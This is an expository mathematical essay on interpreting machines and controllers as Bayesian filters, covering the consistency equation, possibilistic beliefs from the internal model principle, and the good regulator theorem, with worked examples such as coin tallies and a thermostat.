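We can read the tally as learning the bias $h$ of a coin, where $h$ is the probability of +1. Since $h$ can be any number between 0 and 1, the belief is a probability density:

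$$\psi(h \mid i, j) = \frac{h^{\,i-1}(1-h)^{\,j-1}}{B(i,j)}.$$

This is the Beta distribution, and $B(i,j)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is $i/(i+j)$. In state $(1,1)$ every bias is equally likely.

In state $(2,1)$ the density is $2h$ and the mean is 2/3. If +1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $h$, the probability of +1 under the bias $h$, which gives $2h^2$. The total of $2h^2$ over all biases is 2/3, and this is the probability that the belief gave to +1. Dividing by it gives $3h^2$, which is the density for $(3,1)$, the state to which the tally in fact moves. The mean has gone from 2/3 to 3/4. Had −1 arrived, the posterior would have been $6h(1-h)$, which is the density for $(2,2)$. In general, multiplying by $h$ raises the exponent of $h$ by one, which corresponds to adding one to $i$. (The appendix of the 2021 paper prints the exponents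 in $\phi$ the other way round. That would make $h$ the probability of −1, and the consistency equation would fail for this machine.)

The *difference counter* stores only one whole number $k$, which may be negative. It adds each input to $k$, so it keeps track of how many more +1s than −1s have arrived. One way to read it is as deciding between two coins, one that gives +1 with probability 0.75 and one that gives +1 with probability 0.25. The belief in the 0.75 coin is

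$$\psi(\text{0.75 coin} \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1+3^k}.$$

To check this, we can use odds. At $k$ the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin are $3^k$ to 1. An input of +1 is three times as probable with the 0.75 coin as with the 0.25 coin, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3, which gives $3^{k+1}$. An input of −1 divides them by 3. Both agree with the machine's next state. (The formulas in the paper's appendix differ from this one by a factor of 2 and a sign. As printed, the two probabilities add up to one half, and an input of +1 makes the 0.75 coin less likely.)

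The table follows both machines through the inputs +1, +1, −1.

| Input | Tally | Mean bias (Beta reading) | Difference $k$ | Probability of the 0.75 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +1 | (2, 1) | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| +1 | (3, 1) | 3/4 | 2 | 9/10 |
| −1 | (3, 2) | 3/5 | 1 | 3/4 |

Someone who saw all three inputs at once would reach the same belief about the two coins. The 0.75 coin produces this sequence with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.141 and the 0.25 coin with probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.047. The ratio is 3, so the probability of the 0.75 coin is 3/4. Virgo and colleagues prove that if the interpretation of a deterministic machine is consistent at every step, then the belief after any sequence of inputs is the correct posterior given the whole sequence. The proof is by induction, using the posterior after each input as the prior for the next.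 They expect the same to hold for machines with random transitions, but they don't prove it.

The equation also excludes some readings that look just as natural. Suppose we read the difference counter as deciding between a 0.75 coin and a fair one. An input of +1 multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and −1 multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. After one of each, the odds have fallen to 0.75 of their old value but the counter is back where it started, so the same state would have to stand for two different beliefs. If neither coin is ruled out, the reading works only when their biases add up to 1.

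### One machine, several interpretations

Many pairs of coins satisfy that condition. With biases of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds at $k$ are $9^k$, so the state $k = 1$ stands for a probability of 0.9 instead of the earlier 0.75. The equation also holds if we change the odds at $k = 0$ from even to any other positive value. The difference counter therefore has infinitely many consistent interpretations.

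The tally can be interpreted in quite different ways. Each tally state $(i, j)$ has a difference $i - j$, which changes under every input exactly as the difference counter does. Because the function $i - j$ is also surjective, the difference counter is a control-theoretic model of the tally. An observer can therefore interpret a tally state by taking its difference and looking up the corresponding belief. Virgo and colleagues show that this interpretation is consistent and that it gives the tally the two-coin reading.

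In state $(2,1)$, the Beta reading gives the next +1 a probability of 2/3, and the two-coin reading gives it 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. In state $(101, 100)$, the Beta reading has a mean bias of about 0.502, whereas the two-coin reading is the same as in $(2,1)$ because the difference is 1 in both. The Beta reading doesn't work for the difference counter, because an input of +1 followed by −1 returns the counter to its old state but changes the Beta belief for $(1,1)$ into the one for $(2,2)$, which is more concentrated around one half.

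Both readings fit the tally's internal dynamics perfectly, so we can't decide between them by measuring those dynamics. Virgo and colleagues (2025) say that the observer makes this choice, not the system, which raises the question of how much of the model, if any, is in the machine.

### Inputs that an interpretation rules out

If the belief at $m$ gives an input $y$ a probability of 0, both sides of the consistency equation are 0 whatever the machine does next. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*. The machine can still receive it, because its real environment may differ from the assumed one. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, which leaves the posterior undefined, so the definition permits any posterior. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction.

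One example is a machine with three states, $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and two inputs, 1 and 2. The observer assumes that a hidden state is either 1 or 2 and never changes, and that the input always matches it. State $m_0$ represents equal probabilities for 1 and 2, $m_1$ represents certainty that the hidden state is 1, and $m_2$ represents certainty that it is 2. From $m_0$, input 1 leads to $m_1$ and input 2 to $m_2$, as it should if the inputs are reliable. In $m_1$, input 1 changes nothing, but input 2 is subjectively impossible, and the machine's next state after it is random. The same is true of input 1 in $m_2$. The interpretation is still consistent, because the consistency equation does not constrain transitions on subjectively impossible inputs.

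This leniency allows some odd interpretations. For example, we can interpret the desk lamp in a hypothetical world where nobody ever presses its button and the weather never changes. "On" can then stand for certainty that it is raining in Lisbon, and "off" for certainty that it is dry there. Without a press, the lamp's state and the corresponding belief stay the same, as they should when the weather is constant. A press could switch the belief from "rain" to "dry", but this doesn't count against the interpretation because a press is subjectively impossible. The interpretation is consistent and assigns different beliefs to the two states, even though no input it treats as possible ever changes the state.

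Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe their rule as the minimal one and list some stricter alternatives. One could leave some states without an interpretation, add conditions that make the posterior meaningful even after a subjectively impossible input, or require that no such inputs exist. The last requirement would rule out the Lisbon reading, but it would also rule out the seemingly reasonable interpretation of the three-state machine. They leave the choice to future work.

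### Machines with only trivial interpretations

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, because an observer can always assume a hidden state that is unrelated to the inputs and assign the same belief about it to every state of the machine. This is a *trivial interpretation*, and for a large class of machines it is the only kind.

Suppose every input can take a finite machine from any state to any state, including the one it is already in. Pick a state $m$. The probabilities $P_m(y)$ of the different inputs add up to 1, so at least one input $y$ has a positive probability. For that input we can divide the consistency equation by $P_m(y)$:

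$$\psi(x \mid m') = \frac{\sum_{x'} \psi(x' \mid m)\,\kappa(y, x \mid x')}{P_m(y)}.$$

The right side does not depend on $m'$, and the equation holds for every $m'$ that the machine can reach from $m$ under $y$, which by assumption is every state. All states therefore stand for the same belief, and the interpretation is trivial.

The argument uses only one starting state. It is enough that the machine has a single state from which any input can lead anywhere.

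The result makes sense if a state is supposed to store information about the machine's inputs. When the same input can lead to any state, the state gives no reliable information about which input came. However, the result also applies when the state is almost completely reliable. Suppose the three-state machine works as before but has a one-in-a-million chance at every step of jumping to a randomly chosen state. Every transition is now possible, so its only consistent interpretations are trivial, even though someone using it as a sensor would hardly notice the difference. Real devices all have some noise, so the exact equation fits idealized machines much better than physical ones. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar consistency equations exist for approximate Bayesian filtering, and such an equation might tolerate rare faults.

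### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

Because the equation refers only to the machine, the assumed model need not resemble the real environment. Suppose the tally starts at $(1,1)$ and its inputs strictly alternate between +1 and −1. After 100 inputs the state is $(51, 51)$. In the Beta reading, this is a belief that the bias is close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The next input is fully determined by the pattern, but under this belief its probability is one half. In the assumed model the inputs are independent flips, so no number of them could reveal the pattern. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor interpret the reasoner as "unable to perceive the correlations among its inputs".

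The difference counter can go wrong more seriously if the inputs come from a fair coin, because neither of the two hypotheses is then true. Given enough time, the difference $k$ will reach 5 and later −5. Although every update follows Bayes' rule exactly, the belief in the 0.75 coin is 243/244, or about 99.6 per cent, when $k$ is 5, and the belief in the 0.25 coin is equally strong when $k$ is −5.

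This separates the approach from the *free energy principle*, a theory in neuroscience and physics according to which the internal states of many physical systems can be described as inferring what lies outside them. The versions that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor examine base these beliefs on the real environment. They assume that the system and its surroundings together have a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that doesn't change over time, and derive from it what the internal states are supposed to represent. Virgo and colleagues find an equivalent of the interpretation map there, but they don't know whether it obeys any consistency equation. Their own approach needs no stationarity, and it still applies to a reasoner moved to an environment where its inferences no longer hold. As a result, consistency alone doesn't show whether a machine is well adapted to its surroundings.

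### Filters as maps into the system they track

*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) reformulates the consistency equation using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. The main idea is to let a filter produce readings as well as receive them.

For example, when the harbour master gives "swollen" a probability of 0.25, she expects the gauge to read "raised" with probability 0.3. We could build a machine that stores the number 0.25, outputs "raised" with probability 0.3 and "normal" otherwise, and then updates its number as if the gauge had produced that reading. After outputting "raised", it would store 0.65. If the harbour master's starting belief is right, nobody who saw only the readings could tell this machine from the river.

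In the machine, the state 0.25 and the reading "raised" always lead to the state 0.65. The river's state and reading don't determine its next state, because a swollen river that gives the reading "raised" may stay swollen or subside. Virgo calls a machine *unifilar* if its present state, its output and any input together determine its next state, even if the output is random. The term comes from computational mechanics, which studies patterns in random processes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) explains that researchers in that field represent such processes with minimal unifilar machines, known as ε-machines.

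Consider any deterministic machine with states $m$ and an interpretation map $\psi$, and suppose it generates its own readings with probabilities $P_m(y)$. There are two ways to get a reading $y$ and a new hidden state $x$ from a machine state $m$. In the first, the machine outputs $y$ and moves to its next state $m'$, and $x$ is drawn from the belief at $m'$. The pair $(y, x)$ then has probability $P_m(y)\,\psi(x \mid m')$. In the second, a hidden state $x'$ is drawn from the belief at $m$, and the assumed environment takes a step from $x'$ that produces $y$ and $x$. The pair then has probability $\sum_{x'} \psi(x' \mid m)\,\kappa(y, x \mid x')$. The two ways give the same probabilities exactly when the consistency equation holds.

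This is the same kind of condition as for a map of systems, except that the translation is random, because $\psi$ sends a machine state to a probability distribution over hidden states. So a filter is correct if its interpretation map is a map from the filter into the system it models. In a control-theoretic model, the map instead goes from the system to the model.

For any hidden system $\kappa$, there is an idealized filter $B(\kappa)$ whose states are all the possible beliefs about $\kappa$'s hidden state. In the harbour master's case, these are the numbers from 0 to 1. Virgo's main theorem is that random maps from a unifilar machine into $\kappa$ correspond one to one to deterministic maps from the machine into $B(\kappa)$. Such a deterministic map assigns a belief to each state of the machine so that the machine's updates match the ideal filter's for every reading with positive probability.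 The machine's states can be much simpler than the beliefs themselves.

The *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to track moving objects, shows why this is practical. It assumes that the hidden state changes by a linear rule and that both the changes and the measurements have normally distributed noise. If the prior is a normal distribution, so is the posterior, and the filter only has to store a mean and a variance (or, for several quantities, a table of variances and covariances). Suppose a buoy drifts along a channel, and the filter's state is a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 3. The measurement error has a variance of 1, and drift between measurements adds 2.25. A measurement of 14 metres is 4 metres more than expected. The filter moves its mean by 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of that difference, to 13 metres. The measurement also reduces the variance to 0.75, and drift then brings it back to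 3, so the new state is (13, 3). The interpretation map sends each pair to the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the theorem applies. (The formula that Virgo prints for the new mean leaves out the expected values, so it is correct only when they are zero.) Conjugate priors are the special case in which the hidden state doesn't change, so the tally is a filter in the same sense.

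Turning a system with hidden states into a machine whose states are beliefs is also common elsewhere. Reinforcement learning researchers do it to convert a decision problem with hidden states into one where the agent can see the state, because the state is the agent's own belief. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that the resulting machine is unifilar for systems that receive actions and return observations. In 2023 Virgo noticed a resemblance to *determinisation*, an old construction in automata theory, but left the exact relation open. Determinisation replaces an automaton that may have several possible next states with one whose next state is always definite. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026) applies a general version of it to machines with random transitions and obtains unifilar machines that carry out Bayesian updates. The original construction uses no probabilities,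 and each state of the new automaton is a possibilistic belief, represented by a set of states of the old one.

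## How a copy of the environment becomes a belief about it

A control-theoretic model maps environment states to controller states. An interpretation map runs in the opposite direction, so Baltieri and colleagues turn the model "upside down" to obtain one. For each controller state, they collect all the environment states that the model maps to it. This set of possible states is a possibilistic belief. They then show that these beliefs change as Bayesian filtering prescribes, provided that the assumed environment is less predictable than the real one.

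### From fibres to beliefs

The argument works for any two autonomous systems $X$ and $M$ where $M$ models $X$. Let $\mu: X \to M$ be the surjective function that translates the states.

In the internal model principle, $M$ is the controller as it behaves on target. If the uniqueness assumption holds, $X$ is the environment. Otherwise, $X$ is the whole system of environment, plant and controller.

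The fibre $\mu^{-1}(m)$ is the set of all $x$ with $\mu(x) = m$. Someone who knows $\mu$ and sees that the controller is in state $m$, but knows nothing else about the present, can conclude only that $X$ is in one of the states in $\mu^{-1}(m)$. Baltieri and colleagues take this set as the belief that goes with $m$. Because $\mu$ is surjective, every such belief contains at least one state.

In the four-phase example, the model map takes each phase to its parity. Controller state 0 therefore stands for the belief "phase 0 or 2", and controller state 1 for "phase 1 or 3".

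The proof also needs a coarser version of the environment's rule, which lets the environment move to any state that the controller can't distinguish from the true next one:

$$\overline{\mathrm{upd}}_X(x) = \{x' \in X : \mu(x') = \mu(\mathrm{upd}_X(x))\}.$$

This *blurred* rule finds the true next state, then replaces it with the whole fibre containing it. For the four phases, it gives the following.

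| Phase now | Controller state | True next phase | Next phase under the blurred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 2 |

Phases 0 and 2 have the same entry in the last column, as do phases 1 and 3, so the phase affects the blurred rule only by being even or odd.

### The beliefs move with the controller

Proposition IV.2 of the paper compares two ways of finding the next belief. We can let the controller take a step and look up the fibre of its new state. Or we can start with the fibre of its present state, apply the blurred rule to every member, and pool the results. According to the proposition, both give the same set:

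$$\mu^{-1}(\mathrm{upd}_M(m)) = \bigcup_{x \in \mu^{-1}(m)} \overline{\mathrm{upd}}_X(x).$$

To prove it, take any $x$ in the fibre of $m$. Since $\mu(x) = m$, the definition of a model gives

$$\mu(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)) = \mathrm{upd}_M(\mu(x)) = \mathrm{upd}_M(m).$$

So the true next state of $x$ lies in the fibre of $\mathrm{upd}_M(m)$, and the blurred rule takes $x$ to that whole fibre. The same is true of every other member of the fibre of $m$. Every set in the union on the right therefore equals the set on the left.

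Both parts of the definition of a model, agreement with the dynamics and surjectivity, matter here. If the translation didn't agree with the dynamics, the sets in the union could differ. This happens, for example, if the translation groups the phases into early (0 and 1) and late (2 and 3). The blurred rule then takes phase 0 to {0, 1} and phase 1 to {2, 3}, so the belief "early" becomes the set of all four phases, which is not a fibre. Surjectivity guarantees that the union contains at least one set. Without it, a controller state could correspond to no environment state and have an empty fibre. The blurred rule would take that fibre to the empty set, even if the controller's next state had a non-empty fibre.

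### Adding observations

Proposition IV.2 describes beliefs that change over time, but a Bayesian filter also has to respond to observations. Theorem IV.5 supplies them in the most generous way possible. In the assumed model, the environment first emits a copy of its present state as the observation and then moves according to the blurred rule. If $\kappa(x')$ is the set of pairs of an observation $y$ and a new state $x$ that can follow from $x'$, then

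$$\kappa(x') = \{(y, x) : y = x' \text{ and } x \in \overline{\mathrm{upd}}_X(x')\}.$$

Baltieri and colleagues treat this as a *possibilistic Markov kernel*, which assigns a non-empty set of outcomes to each state, whereas an ordinary Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution over outcomes. The interpretation map $\mu^{-1}$ is also a possibilistic Markov kernel.

The machine receives the observation $y$, but its update rule, $c(y, m) = \mathrm{upd}_M(m)$, does not depend on it. The real controller has no sensor for the phase. The observation is an imaginary input that the theorem adds to give the controller the form of a filter.

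The consistency equation from the previous section has a direct counterpart for sets. Where the probabilistic equation adds up products over hidden states, the possibilistic one asks whether there is a hidden state for which both factors are possible. The equation becomes an equality between two sets of pairs $(y, x)$, one pair of sets for each $m$:

$$\{(y,x) : (y,x) \in \kappa(x') \text{ for some } x' \in \mu^{-1}(m)\}$$
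$$=\ \{(y,x) : y \text{ is possible at } m \text{ and } x \in \mu^{-1}(c(y,m))\}.$$

An observation is possible at $m$ if some state in the belief at $m$ can emit it. The left side contains everything that could happen next according to the belief and the assumed model. The right side pairs each possible observation with every state that the machine's next belief allows.

On the left side of the equation, the observation $y$ is the hidden state itself, so it can be any member of $\mu^{-1}(m)$. The new state $x$ can be any member of $\overline{\mathrm{upd}}_X(y)$, which is the fibre of $\mathrm{upd}_M(m)$ for every such $y$. On the right side, the observation can also be any member of $\mu^{-1}(m)$, and the machine's next belief is always the fibre of $\mathrm{upd}_M(m)$ because its update doesn't depend on the observation. Both sides equal the product $\mu^{-1}(m) \times \mu^{-1}(\mathrm{upd}_M(m))$,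 so the equation holds.

For controller state 0 in the four-phase example, both sides consist of the pairs (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Someone who reasons with the assumed model and observes "phase 2" learns which phase the environment was in, but she is as uncertain about the next phase as before, because in the assumed environment phases 0 and 2 can each lead to phase 1 or phase 3.

Observing phase 1 is subjectively impossible in controller state 0, so the equation doesn't constrain what happens after that observation. If it occurred, the controller would move to state 1, which stands for "phase 1 or 3", although phase 1 leads to an even phase. The belief would be false, but the reading would still count as consistent. This never happens on target, because the controller's state and the phase then have the same parity.

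### Why the rule has to be blurred

We blur the rule, even though we know it exactly, because the equation would fail if the assumed environment followed the true rule while the observation still revealed the phase. In controller state 0, only the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) could then occur. The right side of the equation would still contain all four pairs, because the controller moves to state 1 after either observation and state 1 still stands for {1, 3}. A correct reasoner who observed phase 2 would be certain that phase 3 comes next, but no controller state stands for this certainty.

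The same holds beyond the four-phase example whenever the observation reveals the present state and the true rule is deterministic. The correct posterior then always has exactly one member, so the equation can hold only if every controller state that follows another has a fibre with a single member. Each such controller state therefore identifies the environment's state completely.

We could instead keep the true rule and make the observation less informative. If the environment emits the same signal in every phase, the belief alternates between {0, 2} and {1, 3} under the true rule, as the controller requires. A signal that reveals only the parity also works, because the belief already determines the parity. In the four-phase example, then, the blur is needed only to offset an observation that the theorem introduced.

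In other cases the blur is necessary even without observations. Suppose a disturbance fades from strong to weak to none and then stays at none, while the controller has only one state on target, which is a trivial model of the disturbance. This state's fibre, and so the controller's belief, is {strong, weak, none}. Under the true rule, a reasoner with no evidence would narrow this belief to {weak, none} after one step and {none} after two. The controller's state doesn't change, so its belief can't change either. The blurred rule removes the conflict by allowing the assumed disturbance to strengthen again at any time. Virgo and colleagues later dealt with the same mismatch by keeping the true environment and letting the reasoner forget.

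Baltieri and colleagues describe the blurred rule as a kind of approximation of the true one, but it can be poor over longer periods. Starting from phase 0, the real environment has only one possible history over the next four steps. The assumed environment has two options at each step, so it has 16 possible histories, including 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which the real counter never produces. The blurred rule preserves only the alternation between even and odd, which is also all that the controller's own dynamics contain.

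### What the diagrams contribute

The paper proves these results with *string diagrams*, in which boxes represent processes and wires carry states between them. Splitting a wire copies the state, and ending a wire discards it. The diagrams are valid in every *Markov category*, an abstract setting for processes with uncertain outcomes that can be run one after another or side by side. Its defining rule is that running a process and discarding the result amounts to discarding the input, which can hold only if a process always has some result.

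Two Markov categories matter here. The first contains finite sets and tables of probabilities, and there the rule requires the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to 1. The second contains sets and *total relations*, which assign at least one possible outcome to every input. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) calls this requirement the relational analogue of normalizing probabilities. The fibres therefore must not be empty, which is why Baltieri and colleagues require surjective maps when they invert models.

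Some processes in both categories are deterministic, meaning they involve no uncertainty. In the diagrams, a process is deterministic exactly when copying its result is the same as running it separately on two copies of the input. A die roll is not deterministic, because two rolls can show different numbers. In the category of total relations, the deterministic processes are the ordinary functions, such as the model map and the controller's update rule.

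With diagrams, we have to draw the consistency equation only once. If we read the drawing with probabilities, it is the equation that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor use for machines like the difference counter. If we read it with total relations, it is the equality between sets of pairs above. So filtering with sets is Bayesian by the same definition as filtering with probabilities, and the two differ only in what "uncertain" means.

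The diagrams also show why the observation can be ignored. Baltieri and colleagues' proof of Theorem IV.5 relies on a property called *positivity*. Suppose an uncertain step produces an intermediate result, and a second step produces a final outcome from it. If the outcome is certain even though the intermediate result is not, positivity implies that the intermediate result carries no information about the outcome. In the example, whichever phase we choose from {0, 2}, advancing it by one gives a phase with parity 1, so knowing which phase we chose doesn't help us predict the parity. With the early/late grouping, however, "early" leads to "early" from phase 0 and to "late" from phase 1, so the phase does carry information about what comes next.

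The diagrams are useful for asking whether the theorem still holds when the kind of belief changes. Readers who only want to know whether it is true can use the proof with sets, which is shorter.

### A belief that never learns anything

Baltieri and colleagues call the result a "rather simplistic form of Bayesian filtering" because the observations have no effect. They attribute this to a model of an autonomous system having no inputs through which it could respond to evidence. In the four-phase example, the belief contains two phases after one step and still contains two after a thousand. It changes only because the environment is assumed to have moved to its next phase.

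Yet the real controller does respond to evidence while it is off target. From the start $(e, p, c) = (0, 0, 1)$, the system goes to $(1, 1, 0)$ and then to $(2, 0, 0)$. If we apply the belief reading here too, controller state 1 stands for "phase 1 or 3" at the start, which is false because the phase is 0. After one step, controller state 0 stands for "phase 0 or 2", which is also false because the phase is 1. The plant is now in error, which makes the controller keep its value for one step instead of flipping. The phase advances to 2, and the belief "phase 0 or 2" is true from then on. The error signal corrects the belief, but Theorem IV.5 applies only once errors no longer occur, so it describes how the controller keeps a correct belief but not how it acquires one.

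A second limitation is that the beliefs are always disjoint. Each environment state has only one translation, so it belongs to only one fibre, and no two controller states can represent beliefs that share a possibility. Most reasoners have beliefs that overlap. The harbour master's beliefs about the river included both {swollen, low} and {low}, and anyone who considers two answers to a fixed question and later rules one out also needs overlapping beliefs. With disjoint beliefs, a belief can become narrower only because the environment itself loses variety. For instance, if several kinds of disturbance all die down to the same calm, a controller that moves from "some disturbance" to "calm" goes from several possibilities to one without having observed anything.

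If the model map is one-to-one, each fibre has a single member. The blurred rule then equals the true rule, and the belief is always certain, as Baltieri and colleagues note. This case matters because it arises in Wonham's 2018 version of the principle, where detectability makes the controller a faithful copy of the environment. In the belief reading, such a controller is always certain of the environment's exact state, so Bayesian reasoning has no uncertainty to reduce.

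Every control-theoretic model of an autonomous system yields a belief reading, but not every belief reading comes from such a model. The controller with an idle bit $b$ isn't a model of the environment, but its state $(c, b)$ can stand for the belief that the phase has the parity of $c$. The controller flips $c$ at every step and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the believed parity also flips at every step, and the consistency equation holds with the same $\kappa$ as before. The states $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both stand for {0, 2}, so these beliefs can't be the fibres of any function from phases to controller states.

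Theorems II.13 and IV.5 together give another route to the same reading. By Theorem II.13, the enlarged controller still models the whole system. Applied to that model, Theorem IV.5 gives the state $(1, 0)$ a belief with two members. In both, the plant is on target and the controller is in state $(1, 0)$, but the phase is 1 in one and 3 in the other. If we keep only the part about the environment, the belief is {1, 3}. The useless bit does not change this belief, although it destroys the copy of the environment.

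Virgo and colleagues read the theorem as showing that "being a model" implies "having a model", in senses close to their own. The idle bit shows that the converse fails, at least when the thing modelled is the environment. Baltieri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They consider the control theorists' definition too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, because a Bayesian interpretation can respond to observations and have overlapping beliefs.

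### Probabilities on the fibres

Baltieri and colleagues prove the theorem only for sets. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, tests what changes if the beliefs contain probabilities.

Let the belief at $m$ be any probability distribution on the fibre of $m$, and write $\psi(x \mid m)$ for the probability it gives to $x$, which is 0 when $x$ is outside the fibre. To make the blurred rule probabilistic as well, let the assumed environment emit its present state $x'$ and then draw its next state from the belief at $\mathrm{upd}_M(\mu(x'))$.

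On the left side of the probabilistic consistency equation, the observation $y$ is the present state, so it has probability $\psi(y \mid m)$. If this is positive, $y$ lies in the fibre of $m$, and the next state then has the distribution $\psi(x \mid \mathrm{upd}_M(m))$. The left side is therefore

$$\psi(y \mid m)\,\psi(x \mid \mathrm{upd}_M(m)).$$

On the right, the probability of the observation is $P_m(y) = \psi(y \mid m)$, and the belief at the machine's next state is $\psi(x \mid \mathrm{upd}_M(m))$. The two sides are equal for any distributions on the fibres.

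For example, controller state 0 could assign probability 0.7 to phase 0 and 0.3 to phase 2, while controller state 1 assigns 0.2 to phase 1 and 0.8 to phase 3. The assumed environment then moves from any even phase to phase 1 with probability 0.2 and to phase 3 with probability 0.8. In controller state 0, the probability of observing phase 2 and moving to phase 3 is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on both sides. We could replace 0.7 and 0.2 with any numbers between 0 and 1, because we can construct an assumed environment to fit each choice. Neither the controller nor the real environment determines which choice to use.

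The true rule allows far fewer beliefs. Suppose there are no observations and the assumed environment counts 0, 1, 2, 3 as the real one does. Let $q$ be the probability of phase 0 in controller state 0, so that phase 2 has probability $1 - q$. After one step, phases 1 and 3 have probabilities $q$ and $1 - q$, which must match the belief in controller state 1. After another step, phase 1 becomes phase 2 and phase 3 becomes phase 0, so phase 2 has probability $q$ and phase 0 has probability $1 - q$. But the controller is back in state 0, where phase 0 must have probability $q$. So $q = 1 - q$, and both phases have probability one half.

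The equation alone doesn't make the beliefs certain about parity. Under the true rule, it is also satisfied by a reading in which controller state 0 gives phases 0 and 2 a probability of 0.4 each and phases 1 and 3 a probability of 0.1 each, with the even and odd phases exchanged in controller state 1. Two steps return this belief to itself, as required. An observer has reason to be certain that the phase is even only because she knows how the controller and the environment line up on target. The model map contains that information, so the fibres contribute more to the theorem than a solution of the consistency equation.

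Probabilities therefore add little to the theorem. They are arbitrary under the blurred rule, and under the true rule the four-phase cycle forces an even split within each fibre. They don't summarize evidence about the current phase in either case, so sets are the more natural form of belief here.

### The environment as a "convenient fiction"

In his 1976 paper, Wonham remarked that the environment can be seen as a "convenient fiction". As Baltieri and colleagues quote him, a designer uses it to specify which signals the system must track, and which disturbances it must reject, with zero error in the limit. For example, an engineer who wants to cancel constant disturbances can postulate an environment that starts at some level and stays there, without believing that a real machine produces them. The imaginary environment is a compact way to list all the disturbances the controller has to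 handle.

Baltieri and colleagues think the belief reading makes this remark clearer. In their theorem, the environment supplies the model that a reasoner assumes. That model could describe the physical world around the controller, but it only has to satisfy the consistency equation.

The uncertainty in the controller's belief depends on how much detail the designer chose to put into the environment. In the four-phase example, the plant responds only to whether the phase is odd or even, so the same plant and controller would work just as well with two phases or eight. With two phases, controller state 0 would stand for {0}, and the belief would always be certain. With eight, it would stand for {0, 2, 4, 6}, and the belief would always leave four possibilities open.

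Not every fiction gives a useful interpretation. Suppose the environment has three phases, follows its true rule and gives no observations. The controller returns to state 0 after two steps, so the belief at state 0 must also return to itself after two steps. In a cycle of three, the only non-empty set of phases that two steps leave unchanged is the full set. Controller states 0 and 1 then stand for the same belief, so the interpretation is trivial. The controller also can't regulate in this environment. The parities of the phases run 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the controller would sometimes have to hold its value while the plant is on target, but it always flips in that case.

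Theorem IV.5 on its own supports a weaker conclusion than Baltieri and colleagues' interpretation of it. They construct the model $\kappa$ by blurring the rule of the system that the controller models, so $\kappa$ is derived from the true dynamics, unlike the assumed models of Virgo, Biehl and McGregor. The freedom to choose other environments comes from the consistency equation in general, which many assumed models can satisfy.

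The assumed model also differs slightly from the environment in Wonham's remark. His environment generates the signals that the controller has to deal with, whereas the blurred one may produce sequences of phases that never occur. In the four-phase example this makes no practical difference. Even and odd phases alternate in both environments, and the plant responds to nothing else, so a controller that keeps the plant on target in the real environment would also do so in the blurred one. But if the plant also responded to the difference between phases 0 and 2, an unexpected jump between them could push it off target, and the controller's task would then be harder in the blurred environment than in the real one.

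## A theorem for every regulator, including those that rely on their sensors

Theorem IV.5 covers only regulators that run without input once they are on target. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which must read its sensor even while the room is comfortable. In their good regulator theorem of 2025, Virgo and colleagues drop this restriction, along with the other assumptions of the internal model principle. They prove that an observer can interpret any regulator as holding a possibilistic belief about its environment that it updates as sensor readings arrive. The proof is only a few lines long and relies on a very weak definition of regulation and on letting the imagined reasoner forget things.

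### An agent and its environment as coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues call the regulator an *agent*, since it may be a robot or an animal. The agent has a set of states $M$, a set of possible actions $A$ and a set of possible sensor readings $Y$. A readout function $r: M \to A$ gives the action that goes with each state. An update function $u: M \times Y \to M$ takes the present state and a reading and returns the next state. The environment has a set of states $X$ and a single function $e: X \times A \to X \times Y$, which takes its present state and the agent's action and returns its next state and a reading. (In automata theory, the agent is a Moore machine and the environment a Mealy machine. Virgo and colleagues use other letters; the ones here match the earlier sections.)

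In each time step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends a reading, and the agent changes in response. The joint state $(m, x)$ therefore turns into

$$h(m, x) = (u(m, y),\ x'), \quad \text{where } (x', y) = e(x, r(m)).$$

This joint system is autonomous, like the combination of environment, plant and controller in the internal model principle, but it has no separate plant because the environment includes everything outside the agent. The agent receives only the reading $y$, whereas the controller in Baltieri and colleagues' set-up receives the plant's exact state.

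For example, let the temperature of a room be a whole number from 0 to 4, and let the thermostat be either on or off. In each step the room warms by 1 if the thermostat is on and cools by 1 if it is off, but the temperature never goes above 4 or below 0. The sensor then reads the new temperature as low (0 or 1), mid (2) or high (3 or 4). A low reading switches the thermostat on, a high reading switches it off, and a mid reading leaves it as it is.

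Suppose the thermostat is on and the room is at 2. In one step, the room warms to 3, the sensor reads "high", and the thermostat switches off. So (on, 2) leads to (off, 3).

### Regulating sets

The observer specifies the goal as a *good set* $G$ of joint states. If the good temperatures are 1 to 3, then $G$ contains six of the ten joint states, the three good temperatures each with the thermostat on or off. Because $G$ is defined on joint states rather than on temperatures, a goal can also concern the agent's own state, though the goal in this example does not.

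The thermostat doesn't keep the room in the good set from every good start. If it is on while the room is at 3, the room warms to 4, which is outside the set. Virgo and colleagues therefore ask only whether the system stays in the good set from some joint states. A set is *forward-closed* if every joint state in it leads to a state that is also in it. A *regulating set* $R$ is a non-empty forward-closed subset of $G$, and the agent is a *good regulator* if one exists.

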